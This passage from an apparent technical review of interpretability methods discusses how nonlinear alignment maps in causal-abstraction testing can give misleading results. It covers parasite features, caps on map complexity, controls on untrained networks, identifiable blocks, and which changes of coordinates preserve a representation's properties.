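*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that success with a linear map can mislead too. A language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects is given an extra neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The intervention swaps values along the line halfway between this direction and the neuron's. With "the man" as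 the base and "the woman" as the source, the neuron's value differs by 2, so the swap adds 1 along the neuron and 1 along the verb direction. If this changes "is" to "are", the model appears to use gender to choose the verb's number.

They call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that steers the output, although the model never connects them. This resembles the disconnected and dormant parts that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the model uses the steering direction all the time, so the swapped state may look normal. The paper reports parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

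An easy way to check the algorithm supposed in the thought experiment is to use two sentences about women. The swap then changes nothing and the model still continues with "is", whereas the algorithm predicts "are". This check would not detect a parasite feature whose algorithm also fits the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Testing one specific hypothesis

A nonlinear map is more informative if the researcher fixes its form in advance. The magnitude edit for small GRUs meets this condition, because it can only rescale token vectors by a simple formula and cannot store answers for individual lists. Manifold steering is also constrained, because the researchers fit the curve to average states instead of to the results of interventions. In both cases, the hypothesis could easily have failed.

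For a variable in superposition, the specific hypothesis would be a dictionary that gives the feature directions, which features carry the variable, and which features never occur together. The map for the triangle needs only this information. Researchers could then test the dictionary on combinations of features that were not used to choose the map. They rarely know this much about a language model, but a wrong dictionary should produce visible errors on these combinations, whereas a RevNet could learn to compensate for the errors.

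### Capping complexity

Without a specific hypothesis, one could limit the size of φ or report IIA at several sizes. Researchers have tried this with probes, since a powerful probe can also compute a property that the network doesn't represent. Sutter and colleagues list the proposed remedies, none of which settled the debate over probe complexity. They include measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions.

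It isn't obvious where to cap the complexity of the alignment map. In the task with comparisons A, B and C, even a one-layer RevNet with a hidden size of four gave nearly perfect IIA for the first algorithm in a normally trained network. Yet the ten-layer RevNet was too small for copying the first object. The complexity of the map depends on the algorithm as well as on how the network stores its variables, so finding a simpler map for one hypothesis than for another doesn't prove that the network uses the one with the simpler map.

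*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes two entries in a competition on locating variables in language models that extended DAS with nonlinear functions. One entry deliberately used a less powerful function than the other. Some of the nonlinear scores reached 100% at the best layer. We can't tell how much the language model contributed to these scores without testing the same functions on a network that lacks the variable.

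A cap on parameters is especially awkward under superposition. The SAE in Miller and colleagues' main experiment had 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, or about 151 million numbers, while a rotation of the same state takes about 2.7 million. A cap that allowed only rotations would reject even a perfect dictionary. A fairer cap would count only what the researcher fits to the results of swaps. An SAE normally learns its directions from states alone, so only the choice of which entries to swap would count, at one yes-or-no choice per entry.

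### Controls on networks without the variable

A more direct approach is to fit the same kind of map, with the same data and training time, to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores just as well there, the score is not evidence that the trained network learned the variable. This control would have shown that the near-perfect results on Pythia were not such evidence, and it takes little compute compared with training the language model.

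Passing the control is weaker evidence, because an untrained network may lack the parts that can form a parasite feature in a trained one. A second control could test a false algorithm on the *trained* network, such as one where the subject's gender determines the verb. If the map fits that algorithm too, its success on the intended one is little evidence that the network uses it. Networks trained to use a known algorithm, as in the experiment with A, B and C, allow an even better comparison.

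For superposition, the control should measure the effect on the output, not just whether one can read the feature. A random layer can preserve sparse inputs well enough for sparse inference to recover them, much as random measurements do in compressed sensing, so reading a feature from an untrained network would be unsurprising.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three partial safeguards against maps built to pass the test: separate blocks for separate variables, tests for causal influences that the map ignores, and interventions on several variables at once. Separate blocks and simultaneous interventions are good practice, but they don't rule out the theorem's lookup table, which has separate blocks and gives the right output for any combination of swaps.

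### Which blocks are real?

Another option is to choose the blocks before looking at what swaps do, using a criterion that only one choice satisfies. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine it. Some methods can identify blocks of coordinates but not the individual coordinates inside them. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked whether identifying the blocks is enough for interventions in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*

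They proved that it is, if one always swaps whole blocks. If each variable has its own block in one set of coordinates, it will still have its own block after we apply any invertible function, even a nonlinear one, inside each block and then reorder the coordinates. No larger class of changes guarantees this, because any change that mixes blocks breaks the arrangement for at least one possible choice of variables, though it may leave a particular choice intact.

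If φ is a rotation followed by a separate invertible function in each block, a swap gives the same result as with the rotation alone, because φ⁻¹ undoes those functions afterward. A nonlinear map can therefore beat a rotation with the same block sizes only by mixing blocks nonlinearly, as the map for h = (x, y + x²) does when it subtracts x² from the second coordinate. Any limit on the map's flexibility should apply to this mixing.

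Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the problem with mixing by replacing the first of two bits, x_1 and x_2, with their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ. Setting x_1 to 0 then requires copying the second bit into the first, rather than setting one block to a fixed value. The circuit with D_1 and D_2 has the same structure. "Left match and answer" and "left match and right match" are different claims about its variables, even though an invertible function connects them. The theorem doesn't determine which claim is right, because it takes the blocks and their meanings as given.

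A small experiment tested whether edits carry over between separately trained autoencoders. Of ten additional autoencoders, four reconstructed the artificial data well enough to use. The researchers chose an edit in a reference autoencoder, translated it block by block into these four, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. The normalised squared error was at most 0.012, not much above the 0.008 from reconstruction alone. However, the autoencoders' structure matched how the data was generated, and the researchers used labels to identify which block held which variable. Nobody has shown that blocks in a language model meet such conditions.

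For superposition, the theorem applies more naturally to a dictionary's entries than to the state's own coordinates, since a dictionary can have more than d entries. It covers the earlier example, where two dictionaries had different directions for "dog" but swapping the "pet" and "dog" entries together gave the same result with either dictionary. Swapping whole groups of related entries may therefore be safer than swapping single ones. One would still have to identify the groups and avoid setting so many at once that the state is no longer sparse.

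### Which changes of coordinates should count?

The restriction to rotations also depends on which changes of coordinates count as leaving a representation the same, a choice that researchers rarely discuss. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies this choice. Lengths and angles are real properties of the representation if only rotations, reflections and shifts count, but not if any invertible linear map does. The number of dimensions in a subspace is a real property in both cases.

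Some properties of superposition depend on the choice of coordinates. If we multiply every state by an invertible matrix M and adjust the next layer to undo it, the network computes the same function. Each feature's direction a_i becomes Ma_i and each probe b_i becomes M^{-T}b_i, so the dot product b_i·a_j stays the same, but the angle between two feature directions can change. The new coordinates therefore don't affect whether there are more features than dimensions, or how much interference a given probe receives. They can change whether two features are perpendicular and which swaps an orthogonal DAS can make. The set of oblique swaps stays the same, because changing coordinates turns each oblique swap into another oblique swap.

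Attention heads provide a real example. Each head compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. If all the queries are transformed by an invertible matrix and all the keys by a matching one, every dot product stays the same. The angles between keys may change a great deal, but the model's behaviour doesn't. An orthogonal search among the keys would therefore depend on an arbitrary detail of how the model stores its weights. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, where most DAS experiments took place.

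Sparse autoencoders also depend on the choice of coordinates. Their training penalises the squared length of the reconstruction error, and only rotations and reflections preserve that length for every possible error. Stretching the state could therefore change the learned dictionary, even if the network's features haven't changed.

Allowing more changes of coordinates makes a claim more general but leaves fewer properties to make claims about. Yao and colleagues point out that even linear maps can be too permissive when there is little data. If the states for different inputs are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns them into any other linearly independent set of the same size. With 4,096-dimensional states, this can happen for up to 4,096 inputs. If we allow every invertible function, the only property preserved is which inputs share a state. In the theorem, no two inputs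 share a state, so this property can't distinguish one algorithm from another.
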